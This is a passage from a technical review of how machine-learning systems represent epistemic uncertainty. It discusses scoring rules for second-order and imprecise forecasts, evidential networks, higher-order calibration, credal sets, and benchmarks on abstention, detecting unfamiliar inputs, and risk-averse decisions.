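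Bengs and colleagues require only two things of a suitable loss. As tosses accumulate, the reported uncertainty should never rise on average, and should fall at some point. In the long run, the report should concentrate on the true bias. Averaging the squared loss or cross-entropy meets the second requirement but not the first, because the reported uncertainty is zero from the start, so it cannot fall.

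### Doubt supplied by the prior

The usual remedy is to add a penalty, λD(Q‖Q₀), for moving away from a prior Q₀, which is often uniform. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the penalty applies once to the whole data set, λ is 1 and the loss is logarithmic, the total loss is

average of −log p(data | θ) + D(Q‖Q₀) = D(Q‖posterior) − log p(data).

The last term does not depend on the report, and the divergence before it is zero only if Q is the Bayesian posterior, so this loss does get the learner to report doubt. Bengs and colleagues credit Bissiri and colleagues (2016) with a version that covers other losses.

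But the amount of doubt depends on the prior, Q₀, and the loss gives no way to tell which prior is right. With a uniform prior, the best report about the untested coin has a variance of 1/12. If the designer instead chooses one shaped like the belief about the tested coin, the best report has a variance of 1/412, although nobody has tossed the untested coin.

Evidential methods usually apply the penalty to every training example, and then more data never outweigh the prior. Suppose a share h of the tosses land heads. With the logarithmic loss and a uniform prior, the best report is

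Q(θ) ∝ θ^(h/λ) × (1 − θ)^((1 − h)/λ).

This is what a Bayesian with a uniform prior would believe after 1/λ tosses, whatever the actual number, so the programmer in effect sets the weight of evidence by choosing λ. With λ = 0.01, a learner that has seen one head and one tail reports the belief that would be right for the tested coin. With λ = 1, a learner that has seen half a million heads and half a million tails reports a variance of 1/16, not far below the 1/12 it started with.

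Bengs and colleagues prove more generally that the penalty can be too strong or too weak, though their conditions could leave a workable range. For the logarithmic loss, the formula shows that no such range exists, because any fixed λ above zero leaves some doubt that no amount of data can remove. Making λ smaller as the data grow would help, and setting it to 1 divided by the number of tosses gives the Bayesian posterior exactly. Bengs and colleagues object that the uncertainty would again be controlled from outside. This seems harmless for a coin, since anyone can count tosses, but nobody knows how many X-rays in a training set count as evidence about a new one.

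The simulations used the squared loss and a fair coin. They divided the possible biases into 1,000 bins and measured the entropy of the best report, which is 0 bits if all the belief falls in one bin and 9.97 bits if the belief is spread evenly across all of them. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Penalty λ | 10 tosses | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
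| 0.1 | 7.38 | 6.53 | 4.87 | 3.44 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 9.62 | 8.19 | 6.43 | 4.94 | 3.22 |
| 10 | 9.96 | 9.68 | 8.19 | 6.53 | 4.87 |

Without a penalty, the learner was certain after ten tosses. With a penalty, its doubt depended almost entirely on the ratio of λ to the number of tosses, so λ = 10 with 1,000 tosses gave the same 8.19 bits as λ = 1 with 100 tosses. The results were much the same for a coin that lands heads 5 per cent of the time, even though it takes fewer tosses to estimate that coin's bias equally precisely.

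The simulations are better evidence that the reported doubt is arbitrary than that it never goes away. The entropy falls steadily with more tosses, as it would with a single penalty for the whole data set. With a separate penalty for each toss, the number of tosses would make no difference. Under strong penalties, the entropy after 100,000 tosses is 4.87 bits, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. That is more than four times what a Bayesian with a uniform prior would report, but it is still a small amount of doubt, although Bengs and colleagues describe it as far from certainty.

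### Why no other loss works

In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) ask whether a different loss could solve the problem. It would have to reward honest second-order reports in the way that the squared loss rewards honest ordinary ones.

A short proof shows that no loss can be strictly proper if it compares the report with a single outcome. Let L(R, heads) and L(R, tails) be the losses for a second-order report R. A learner whose real belief is Q expects to lose

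∫ [θL(R, heads) + (1 − θ)L(R, tails)] dQ(θ) = mL(R, heads) + (1 − m)L(R, tails).

The expected loss of a report depends only on the mean m of the learner's belief. Let U be the belief about the untested coin and T the belief about the tested one. Both have a mean of 1/2, so a learner that believes U and a learner that believes T expect the same loss from any report. Strict propriety would require the first learner to expect a lower loss from reporting U than from reporting T, and the second to expect the opposite. Both cannot be true, because the two learners expect the same loss from each report. The proof works for any number of outcomes and does not require the loss to be continuous.

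A loss can still be proper without being strictly proper. For example, one could apply the squared loss only to the mean of the report. Honest reporting is then optimal for a learner that believes U, but it isn't rewarded, because the learner would expect the same loss from reporting T or anything else with a mean of 1/2.

The published theorem for classification takes a different route. It states that a loss cannot be proper if it meets either of two conditions:

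- For every outcome, the loss is almost continuous in the report, and one report has a lower loss than another exactly when its mean gives that outcome a higher probability.
- For some outcome y, there are two reports, A and B, such that A gives y a lower mean probability than B but has a lower loss when y occurs. In addition, take the loss for each other outcome minus the loss for y, and add up these differences. The total for A must be no greater than the total for B.

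With two outcomes, the second condition means that A has a lower loss than B whichever outcome occurs, so no one who believed B would report it. The result is more doubtful under the first condition, because the squared loss applied to the mean meets that condition when there are two outcomes, and that loss is proper. The proof relies on finding a belief whose mean is positive but below a certain bound. For this loss the bound is half the mean, so no such belief exists. The theorem is therefore too strong in ruling out proper losses that meet the first condition, though the short proof still rules out strictly proper ones.

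Bengs and colleagues say that their results rule out a large class of losses, including those already in use, but do not completely rule out a suitable one. They also extend the argument to predictions of numerical quantities. They explain that the loss compares a distribution over distributions with a single outcome, skipping the outcome probabilities in between. Scoring the report properly would require observing those probabilities, and they say that such data "cannot exist even in principle".

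The impossibility result depends on how many outcomes someone observes per case, rather than on second-order beliefs themselves, so it is too pessimistic for outcomes that repeat. If each report is scored on two tosses of the same coin, the learner can also state a probability for two heads, and a strictly proper scoring rule will reward an honest answer. That answer differs between the two coins, and the method of training on pairs of answers uses this difference. More tosses reveal more moments of the learner's belief.

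### Testing evidential networks

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, compared the uncertainty that evidential networks report with how much an ordinary network's predictions vary across training sets. To measure this variation, they repeatedly drew training sets from a known process, trained a network on each, and recorded the spread of the networks' predictions for every input. They call this spread the *reference distribution*.

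Their artificial task had one input, x. As x went from 0 to 0.5, the probability of a positive label rose from 0.5 to 0.9 and fell back to 0.5. There were no training data for x between 0.5 and 1. They trained networks on 100, 500 and 1,000 examples and used 100 new training sets to estimate the reference distribution.

Evidential networks that minimised the averaged loss without a penalty reported almost no epistemic uncertainty. The two counts they output were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data, as expected if complete certainty minimises the loss. Adding a penalty widened the reported intervals, but they still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there were no data. Varying the penalty from 0 to 0.5 did not change this pattern much.

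Other evidential methods average the predictions first and then apply the loss to the mean. For yes-or-no outcomes, the counts (1, 1) and (51, 51) then have the same loss, so the training data cannot determine which to report. In 40 runs on the same 1,000 examples, with different random starting values, the counts varied widely. For outcomes that are themselves counts, such as the number of accidents in a week, there is a unique best report, but it is the one that best fits the variability in the data, which need not be related to how much the learner knows.

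Jürgens and colleagues describe the penalty as an "uncertainty budget" because it effectively fixes the total uncertainty across the training cases, which the network then divides among them. They prove that for any data-generating process, there is some penalty strength and some input for which the report differs from the reference. The theorem is weak because the report could still match the reference at another penalty strength. The experiments are stronger evidence, though they cover small artificial problems.

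The choice of reference is also questionable, because a Bayesian's first prediction for the untested coin has no spread across repetitions either. Jürgens and colleagues accept that their reference is a pragmatic choice and not the true epistemic uncertainty. A report that differs from it is not necessarily wrong, but a network that reports near-certainty after 100 noisy examples is wrong by almost any standard. Evidential networks can still do well on benchmarks that only require ranking cases by uncertainty.

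### Scoring a range of probabilities

A similar problem arises when a forecast is imprecise, meaning that it reports a set of probabilities. According to *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025), Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that a scoring rule for imprecise forecasts must either weaken the incentive for honesty or let more precise forecasts dominate some imprecise ones.

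Singh and colleagues consider a forecaster with a credal set who prefers one report to another only if the first scores at least as well under every distribution in the set. They prove that if honesty must always be at least as good as any other report, every forecast has to receive the same score.

The vacuous range from 0 to 1 includes both certainty of heads and certainty of tails. Honesty is best under both certainties for a forecaster who holds this range only if the vacuous report has the lowest possible loss when the coin lands heads and also when it lands tails. But a forecaster who is sure that the coin is fair must do at least as well by reporting exactly 1/2 as by giving the vacuous report. Both conditions can hold only if the two reports always have the same loss. The same reasoning applies to any other range that includes a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

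In 2016 the philosophers Conor Mayo-Wilson and Gregory Wheeler responded to the 2012 result by defending a weaker property, which they call mild immodesty. Roughly, it allows other opinions to look as accurate as one's own. This permits scoring rules that strict propriety excludes, but a forecaster has no reason to report a range instead of a single number if both look equally accurate. Singh and colleagues credit them with warning that scoring rules for ranges can reward false precision.

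More recent proposals also consider the forecast's user. Suppose the user chooses a single probability by the worst-case rule, and the forecaster receives the user's squared loss. The ranges [0.4, 0.9] and [0.1, 0.7] both lead the user to act on 1/2, so they have the same loss as a precise forecast of 1/2. Singh and colleagues prove that something similar happens under any known rule that respects preferences shared by every distribution in the set. They also report that Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) obtained ordinary but not strict propriety for the worst-case rule.

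To get strict propriety, Singh and colleagues make the user's rule random. Suppose the forecaster reports a range from a to b. The user then draws a weight w at random between 0 and 1, acts on the probability wa + (1 − w)b, and again passes on the squared loss. The forecaster knows how the user draws the weight but not which value will come up. If the forecaster's real range is a* to b*, and the forecaster applies the same weight to it, the avoidable part of the loss is

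[wa + (1 − w)b − wa* − (1 − w)b*]².

Averaged over all weights, this is zero only if a = a* and b = b*, so the honest range is the unique best report.

The scheme's weak point is that it assumes the forecaster applies the user's weight to their own beliefs. Suppose the real range is 0.2 to 0.8, but the forecaster takes the midpoint, 0.5, as the probability of heads whatever weight the user draws. Reporting the honest range then increases the loss by 0.03 on average compared with reporting exactly 0.5. The scheme therefore rewards honest doubt only if the forecaster changes their own probability to match each draw. A forecaster who averages the range instead will again report a single number.

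### What outcomes can still check

Outcomes can show that some reports are wrong even if they can't give a learner the right incentive. Ordinary calibration requires, for example, that it rains on about 70 per cent of the days given a 70 per cent chance of rain. *Distribution calibration* is stricter when there are several possible outcomes, because it compares every probability in the prediction with the corresponding frequency.

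For ranges, *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) defines a weak version. The number of events must be at least the sum of the lower probabilities and at most the sum of the upper ones. If a forecaster says 0.5 to 0.7 on each of 100 days, between 50 and 70 of them should be rainy. The paper points out that a forecaster who always says 0 to 1 can never fail, so passing doesn't mean that a range is informative. It doesn't even mean that the range contains the right probability on any given day. The 0.5-to-0.7 forecaster would pass if the true chance of rain were 0.2 on half the days and 1 on the other half.

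Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025), in *A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations*, propose a test for credal sets formed from an ensemble. Ideally, the set for each case would contain the true outcome distribution, but with one label per case nobody can check this directly. If it did, though, some weighted average of the ensemble's predictions would equal the truth, and the truth is always calibrated. They therefore look for a calibrated average:

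1. Train a further network, using a proper scoring rule, to choose weights for the ensemble members in each case.
2. Measure how far the resulting predictions are from being calibrated.
3. Draw imaginary labels from those predictions many times, to see how large this error would be by chance if they were calibrated.
4. Reject the set if the real error is larger than chance would explain.

An earlier test by Mortier and colleagues used the same weights for every case. The new test allows for an ensemble whose members do better on different kinds of cases.

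Failing the test is evidence that the sets miss the true distribution, but passing it doesn't prove that they contain it. Suppose half of a group of X-rays certainly show a fracture, the other half certainly don't, and every network in the ensemble assigns each X-ray a fracture probability of 1/2. These predictions are calibrated, yet the set never contains the true distribution, since the true probability is always 0 or 1. Very wide sets also pass, so the test can detect overconfidence but not excessive doubt.

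### Several labels for the same case

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) show in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* that collecting more than one label per case can distinguish ambiguous cases from a mix of clear ones. In their example, a model gives a 50 per cent chance that a patient needs a cast. The scans that receive this prediction might all be truly ambiguous, or half might clearly show that a cast is needed and half that it is not. With one label per scan, yes and no appear equally often in either situation. If two doctors label each scan independently, ambiguous scans produce yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no equally often, while clear scans produce only yes-yes and no-no.

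A predictor is *higher-order calibrated* if its second-order report matches the actual mix of true probabilities among the cases that receive that report. The report should put all its weight on 1/2 for the ambiguous scans, and half on 0 and half on 1 for the clear ones. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that the expected entropy of a higher-order calibrated report equals the average true entropy among the cases that receive it. Mutual information, their measure of epistemic uncertainty, then reflects how much the true distributions differ among those cases.

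This gives the second-order distribution a ground truth, which Bengs and colleagues say is missing. A single coin has one bias, so there is no sample of biases to compare with a belief about it. But a factory's coins have many biases, and tossing each coin several times provides information about how those biases are spread. The guarantee therefore applies to the group as a whole. It does not assume that the learner started with the right hypotheses, but it does assume that new cases come from the same population, so it does not cover a kind of X-ray that was absent from the calibration data.

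With k labels per case, one can check *kth-order calibration*, ordinary calibration applied to the whole collection of k labels. Johnson and colleagues' second-order calibration is the case of two labels. For yes-or-no questions, kth-order calibration determines the first k moments of the mix. Two labels per case are enough to estimate average aleatoric uncertainty measured by p(1 − p), but measuring it by entropy generally requires more labels. As k grows, kth-order calibration approaches the full version, and the remaining error is at most 1/√k for yes-or-no questions.

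Their simplest method works with an existing classifier. It groups cases with similar predictions, records the proportions of labels for each case in the group, and reports that collection of proportions as the second-order distribution. With two possible labels and two doctors labelling each case, their bound requires about 1,000 cases per group to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. With ten possible labels and ten people labelling each case, the same guarantee requires about 13 million cases per group. The bound is for the worst case, so fewer may be enough in practice.

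They tried the method on CIFAR-10H, the set of photographs that Johnson and colleagues used. They trained a classifier on 45,000 other photographs with one label each, then used half of CIFAR-10H to calibrate it and the other half to test it. They sorted the photographs into 100 groups by the most likely label and its probability. The estimates of aleatoric uncertainty became more accurate with more labels per photograph, and using more than two helped considerably.

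The photographs with the largest share of epistemic uncertainty mostly showed objects from odd angles or in tight crops, but people still found them easy to identify. Those with the largest aleatoric share were mostly blurred or ambiguous, and people disagreed about them. A few of these, including one of a person holding a cat, looked clear, but the labellers had disagreed about them too. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot be used for outcomes that happen only once, such as whether a patient recovers.

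### Whether a calibrated predictor needs anything more

The blog post *Calibration resolves epistemic uncertainty by giving predictions that are indistinguishable* (2024) discusses the idea that calibration makes second-order reports unnecessary. If a predictor's probabilities match the observed frequencies in every test that uses single outcomes, we cannot use those outcomes to distinguish its predictions from the true probabilities. A learner's doubt about its probabilities would then make no visible difference. The post adds that we can't learn a second-order distribution by sampling from it, because "there is no such distribution beyond our conception of it".

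This is a good argument when someone must make one immediate decision about each case, such as a single bet on either coin. But the guarantee covers only what the tests check. A forecaster who always reports the average yearly frequency of rain is calibrated over the year, but gives the same forecast under a clear sky as in a thunderstorm.

The argument also fails once a doctor can ask for a second opinion. In Ahdritz and colleagues' example, the first prediction is 1/2 for both clear and ambiguous scans, and it is perfectly calibrated in each group. A second label for a clear scan perfectly predicts what a third doctor would say, while a second label for an ambiguous scan predicts it no better than a coin toss. Another opinion is therefore worth getting only for the clear scans.

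## Experiments with learning systems

Since data sets don't record how uncertain a learner should have been, researchers set tasks that should be easier for a learner that can tell how much it knows. Three are common:

- *Abstention:* the learner refuses the cases with the highest uncertainty scores, and researchers measure its accuracy on the rest.
- *Detection of unfamiliar inputs:* the learner sees ordinary cases mixed with cases of a kind absent from its training, and should give the unfamiliar ones higher uncertainty scores.
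- *Active learning:* the learner chooses which new examples people should label, and researchers measure how much its predictions improve.

The argument about the two coins implies that results should differ between these tasks. To abstain well, a learner needs only the probability that it is wrong, which a single predictive distribution contains. Abstaining based on epistemic uncertainty alone should work less well. Suppose a learner knows from long experience that 60 per cent of X-rays showing a faint line are fractures. For X-rays showing a dark patch, its hypotheses range from 80 to 100 per cent and average 90. If it refuses the cases with the most epistemic uncertainty, it will refuse the dark patches and answer the faint lines, where it is wrong four times as often. The other two tasks depend more on how much the learner knows about a case, so a single distribution should be less useful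 for them.

### Forests that can refuse to answer

Shaker and Hüllermeier tested their Bayesian and Levi agents on abstention, using data sets from the UCI repository, a public collection. They used random forests, which combine decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases into groups through a series of questions, then predicts from the labels of the training cases in the same group. In each of 100 runs, they trained ten trees on a random 70 per cent of the data and tested them on the rest.

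The Bayesian agent gave the trees equal weight at first, then reweighted them by how well they explained the training data. The Levi agent let each tree's initial weight vary between half and twice an equal share and kept all the resulting predictions.

When the agents refused cases by total uncertainty, their accuracy was almost identical at every refusal rate. The Bayesian agent's total uncertainty is the entropy of one averaged distribution, so anyone given only that distribution could calculate the same score and refuse the same cases. The Levi agent's total uncertainty is the highest entropy in its credal set, which nobody can calculate from the average alone, but this extra information made almost no difference to how well it chose cases to refuse.

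The averaged distribution also partly reflected the shortage of evidence, because the trees used a correction like the formula for the coins. With two labels, the trees assign a fracture a probability of 2/3 in a group whose only training case is a fracture, and 101/102 in a group with 100 fractures out of 100 cases. The learner is therefore more likely to refuse a case from the group with little evidence, even though it reports only probabilities.

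The agents differed more when they used only the epistemic part of their uncertainty. The Levi agent's generalized Hartley measure seemed to do better than the Bayesian agent's mutual information. Shaker and Hüllermeier take this as evidence that the Hartley measure is a reasonable measure of epistemic uncertainty. But any score that predicts mistakes will do well at abstention, whatever causes the mistakes, so a supposedly epistemic score can do better by also measuring some aleatoric uncertainty.

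The experiment also included no probabilistic agent. It shows that the average prediction of ten trees is enough for good abstention, but not that a single tree's prediction would be. Obtaining the average still required training all ten trees.

### Sets and distributions from the same networks

Comparisons of Bayesian and credal methods often use different networks for each, so a difference in results may come from the networks. In *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by building both representations from the same predictions. For each image, they collected four to ten predictive distributions. They weighted these equally to form a second-order distribution, and took the lowest and highest probability for each label to form a credal set.

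The experiments covered six kinds of model, including ordinary ensembles and dropout, with each kind trained ten times. The main comparison had four tests of abstention and four of detecting unfamiliar inputs. The images showed everyday objects, ships, and tissue samples that might contain cancer.

The table shows average results for one abstention test and two detection tests. The abstention score is accuracy averaged over all refusal rates. The detection score is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5.

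| Measure of epistemic uncertainty | Representation | Abstention, everyday objects | Detecting house numbers | Detecting ships from other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | Distribution | 0.9807 | 0.7657 | 0.8694 |
| Variance | Distribution | 0.9815 | 0.7694 | 0.8655 |
| Distance from a central prediction | Distribution | 0.9823 | 0.8174 | 0.8822 |
| Generalized Hartley | Set | 0.9822 | 0.8303 | 0.8856 |
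| Upper minus lower entropy | Set | 0.9764 | 0.7797 | 0.8516 |
| Largest gap between upper and lower probability | Set | 0.9819 | 0.8038 | 0.8768 |

The generalized Hartley measure had the highest average in all four detection tests. The distance measure had the most statistically significant wins in each of the four abstention tests, although the differences in accuracy were tiny. The entropy difference came last in every abstention test, as one might expect from its odd behaviour with the coins.

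The choice of measure mattered more than the choice between a set and a distribution. In the house-number test, the best and worst measures for distributions scored about 0.05 apart, as did the best and worst for sets. The best set measure beat the best distribution measure by only 0.013.

Wang and colleagues isolate the effect of the representation, but the two representations contain very similar information. Anyone with the list of predictions can calculate the credal set, so a user of the second-order distribution can also compute the Hartley measure. The main comparison also leaves out the highest probability in the averaged prediction, so it can't show how much either representation improves on a single distribution.

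Some scoring methods make that comparison harder because a parameter chosen by the user can decide the result. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2025) converts every prediction to a credal set and adds two penalties: the distance from the observed outcome to the nearest member of the set, and λ times the set's imprecision, which is zero for any single distribution. For a toss of a fair coin, a report of exactly 1/2 has a penalty of log 2, and the vacuous range from 0 to 1 has a penalty of λ log 2. If λ is below 1, the vacuous report scores better even when the coin is known to be fair, so the ranking reflects the user's tolerance for imprecision rather than how much the learner knew.

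### Whether the two estimates differ

A second-order distribution is supposed to give separate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) checked whether these estimates differ. They trained image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and used twelve methods to produce second-order distributions. They then split the entropy of each averaged prediction into expected entropy and mutual information.

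Ranking the images by either part gave nearly the same order. The rank correlation between the two parts, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods. On CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of images of everyday objects, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45. The split also contributes, because its two parts are nonnegative and add up to the total, so both must be small whenever the averaged prediction is confident. If a learner gives one of two labels a probability of 0.99, the total is 0.08 bits and neither part can be larger. A collection with many easy images and some hard ones will therefore tend to produce correlated estimates.

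Combining different sources of information worked better. One score measured the distance between an image's embedding and those of the training images, and the other measured the uncertainty of an ordinary network's prediction. Their rank correlation was only 0.15. The distance score also detected corrupted images best, but it had been tuned on corruptions of the same strength, and its advantage disappeared when the corruption was stronger.

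Later results vary with the task and method. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.91 for one Bayesian network. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025), which tracks moving objects, reports a correlation of 0.048. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes a text classifier with a separate component trained to predict human disagreement. Removing that component cut the correlation between the aleatoric score and actual disagreement from 0.785 to 0.356 but did not affect the epistemic score.

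An estimate of epistemic uncertainty can have a low correlation with aleatoric uncertainty and still be wrong. A random number, for example, would be uncorrelated with aleatoric uncertainty but would not measure epistemic uncertainty. To test an estimate, researchers need a case in which they know what its value should be.

Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, created such cases. They took the inputs from 13 real data sets but generated the outputs by drawing a function from a known prior and adding noise. Because they knew the prior, they could work out which functions remained plausible after the learner had seen its training data.

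One definition of a learner's epistemic uncertainty is the extra loss it should expect from using its own prediction instead of the true function's. With squared loss, this is the posterior variance plus the squared distance between the learner's prediction and the posterior mean. Suppose a probabilistic agent has seen one coin flip land heads and now predicts heads with certainty. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean is 2/3 and the variance is 1/18, so the agent's epistemic uncertainty is 1/18 + (1/3)² = 1/6. By this definition, the agent has high epistemic uncertainty even though its single hypothesis has no spread.

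Across 312 tasks, the rank correlation between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for 17 methods. The two best methods used Gaussian processes, which are typically less certain far from their training data. An evidential network was among the two worst. Every method's estimates followed the posterior variance more closely than they followed the full epistemic uncertainty, because they largely missed the error in the learner's own prediction.

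The true posterior variance and the true aleatoric uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.42. An ordinary ensemble's estimates of the two had a correlation of 0.36, which is not a sign that the ensemble failed to separate them. Wizgall and colleagues conclude that the problem is less severe than Mucsányi and colleagues had suggested, at least when variance is the standard. However, their tasks were to predict numbers from tables, so their results don't show whether the very high correlations for ImageNet classifiers were mistaken.

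They also tested whether detecting unfamiliar inputs is a good substitute for measuring epistemic uncertainty. They trained learners on white wines and asked them to detect red ones. At first, the methods ranked in nearly the same order on detection as on estimating true epistemic uncertainty. But most red wines lie far from the white ones, so measuring distance alone gave a detection score of 0.98. When they compared red and white wines at equal distances from the training data, the two rankings no longer agreed. The ensemble was best at detection, with a score of 0.67, while the two methods that had best estimated epistemic uncertainty scored below 0.55.

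### When ordinary confidence is enough

The simplest uncertainty score uses the highest probability in a network's predictive distribution, called *softmax confidence* after the function that produces the probabilities. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) calls it the most popular score for deciding when to abstain.

Softmax confidence has long been hard to beat for deciding which cases a classifier should refuse to answer. *SelectiveNet* (2019) compared it with the variance of 100 dropout predictions on CIFAR-10. The network's error rate was 6.79 per cent when it answered every case. When it answered only 80 per cent of them, the error rate was 1.05 per cent if softmax confidence was used to choose the cases and 1.08 per cent if dropout variance was used. A network trained specifically to decide which cases to refuse reduced the error rate to 0.86 per cent.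 Softmax confidence therefore isn't the best possible score, but the improvement did not come from representing epistemic uncertainty.

Mucsányi and colleagues found much the same on ImageNet. Most methods scored within 0.014 of an ordinary network on how reliably they assigned higher uncertainty to wrong answers than to right ones. Evidential networks scored better but were less accurate, and their advantage disappeared among networks of similar accuracy.

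In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026), the best uncertainty score depended on the task, as expected from the argument. The highest probability in an ensemble's averaged prediction was better than mutual information for deciding when to abstain, because mistakes come from both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Mutual information was more useful for detecting unfamiliar images.

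A single predictive distribution can still be useful for detecting unfamiliar images. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) reports detection scores from 0.75 to 0.99 across image collections and networks. These scores are compatible with an inability to represent epistemic uncertainty. The two coins show that very different states of knowledge can lead to the same report, but in a particular collection, unfamiliar images may usually get less confident predictions. The paper's argument that a system unable to represent epistemic uncertainty should score 0.5 is therefore too strict. The paper also shows that detection based on confidence is unreliable when the inputs have few dimensions, because points far from the training data can then get very confident predictions.

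A recent credal method makes it possible to test how much can be learned from a network's output probabilities. In *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026) take one trained network and measure how far its probability for a label could move while the predictions still explain the training data reasonably well. They multiply the label's odds by the same factor for every input, and find the largest and smallest acceptable factors. These factors give a range of probabilities for the label, and the ranges for all labels define the credal set.

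The factors are the same for every case, so two cases with the same predictive distribution always get the same credal set. If the acceptable factors run from 1/1.5 to 1.5, every prediction of 1/2 becomes a range from 0.4 to 0.6, whether the training data contained a thousand similar cases or none. The output has the form of a Levi agent's belief, but it is the same for the tested coin and the untested one.

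In their October 2026 paper on risk-averse decisions, Löhr and colleagues compared this method with credal sets from ensembles and with their own sets, which use the number and closeness of similar training cases. All the learners were trained on CIFAR-10 and had to detect images from other datasets.

| What the credal set depends on | Other objects (CIFAR-100) | Other objects (TinyImageNet) | House numbers | Places |
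|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network's probabilities | 0.859 | 0.857 | 0.911 | 0.871 |
| The range of an ensemble's predictions | 0.918 | 0.912 | 0.971 | 0.920 |
| Nearby training cases | 0.931 | 0.929 | 0.980 | 0.941 |

The method in the bottom row also uses only one trained network. It does better than the method in the top row because it uses the network's embeddings and the stored training cases, which contain information that the output probabilities leave out. This result is some of the best experimental support for the lost-information argument. However, all three methods used the entropy difference as their score, and another function of the network's probabilities might narrow the gap.

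Löhr and colleagues acknowledge a limit of the test, citing Li and colleagues (2025). A learner's uncertainty is about the label, not about whether it has seen such an input before. A program that separates animals from vehicles may be right to call a zebra an animal with near certainty, even if it has never seen one.

Credal sets built from a single distribution can still do well on other tests. Hofman and colleagues measured how often their sets contained the true label proportions, estimated from many people's answers for each case, and how wide the sets had to be. On CIFAR-10, their method balanced coverage and width better than three rivals. It also beat a method based on ensembles and relative likelihood at high coverage and roughly matched it at medium coverage. A fixed rule for widening each prediction can therefore capture much of a network's typical error, even if it does not reflect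 how the evidence differs between cases with the same prediction.

### Choosing what to learn

Active learning should show the weakness of a single distribution more clearly. A program that requests labels where its predictions have the highest entropy would be as likely to toss the tested coin again as the untested one, although it would learn far less from the tested coin.

Hofman and colleagues applied their method to TabPFN, a pretrained network for tabular data, and used it to choose which labelled examples to add. They report that the chosen examples were informative compared with randomly chosen ones. Their credal sets depend only on the predictive distribution, so this result is not evidence that active learning requires a second-order representation. It suggests that a single distribution can help in choosing which examples to label, even if it can't be used to distinguish the coins.

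*The Neural Testbed*, by Ian Osband and colleagues, is more relevant to the argument because it tests joint predictions. It found that some popular Bayesian methods accurately predicted single outcomes but poorly predicted several outcomes together. Performance in later decision problems depended on the quality of the joint predictions, as the film and reward examples would suggest. These results support the narrow claim about reporting outcomes one at a time, but they do not show whether a learner needs a separate distribution over hypotheses.

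### Avoiding disasters

Some decisions depend mainly on the worst results. Löhr and colleagues measure these by *conditional value at risk*, the average loss over, for example, the worst 1, 5 or 20 per cent of cases. To minimise it, a learner needs good estimates of small probabilities, the ones it is most likely to get wrong. Their method therefore chooses the prediction with the lowest worst-case penalty for large losses across all the distributions in the credal set.

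They tested it on images of human tissue corrupted at five levels of severity. At every level, its conditional value at risk was as low as or lower than that of every alternative they tested. Its average loss was slightly higher on clear images and lower on badly corrupted ones.

A simulated driving task shows more directly how a credal set can change a decision. A car can take a long, safe route or a short one across three dangerous squares, where it crashes on about 27 per cent of drives. Before choosing, the agent sees what happened on a limited number of earlier crossings of each square. Löhr and colleagues compared three agents:

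- An agent that used the observed crash rate and maximised average reward always took the short route, which is better on average despite the crashes.
- An agent that used the observed crash rate but tried to avoid the worst results took the short route while it had few observations, because it had not yet seen a crash and estimated the risk as zero.
- An agent that used the same risk-averse rule with a credal set always took the long route and never crashed.

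If the three squares are equally dangerous, each causes a crash about 10 per cent of the time. Five crossings of one square will then all be safe about 59 per cent of the time, so an estimate of zero is a common mistake. A credal set of the kind used earlier, with α = 0.15, would still allow a crash probability of up to 0.32 after five safe crossings.

The comparison did not include a Bayesian agent, which might have done just as well. With a uniform prior, the probability of a crash on a square after k safe crossings is 1/(k + 2), or 1/7 after five. This is at least as high as the true risk for up to eight safe crossings, and the risk-averse rule rejects the short route even at the true risk. An agent that averaged over possible crash rates and kept only the resulting probability would therefore also have taken the long route. The experiment is strong evidence against trusting the best-fitting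 hypothesis when data are scarce, but weaker evidence that the agent needs a set.

### Robots that expect the worst

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that use sets of probability distributions with Bayesian agents. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave some hypotheses without probabilities, and it chooses the action with the highest expected reward in the worst case those hypotheses allow. When it rules out a possibility, it keeps a record of the reward it would have expected there, so that its later choices stay consistent with its original plan.

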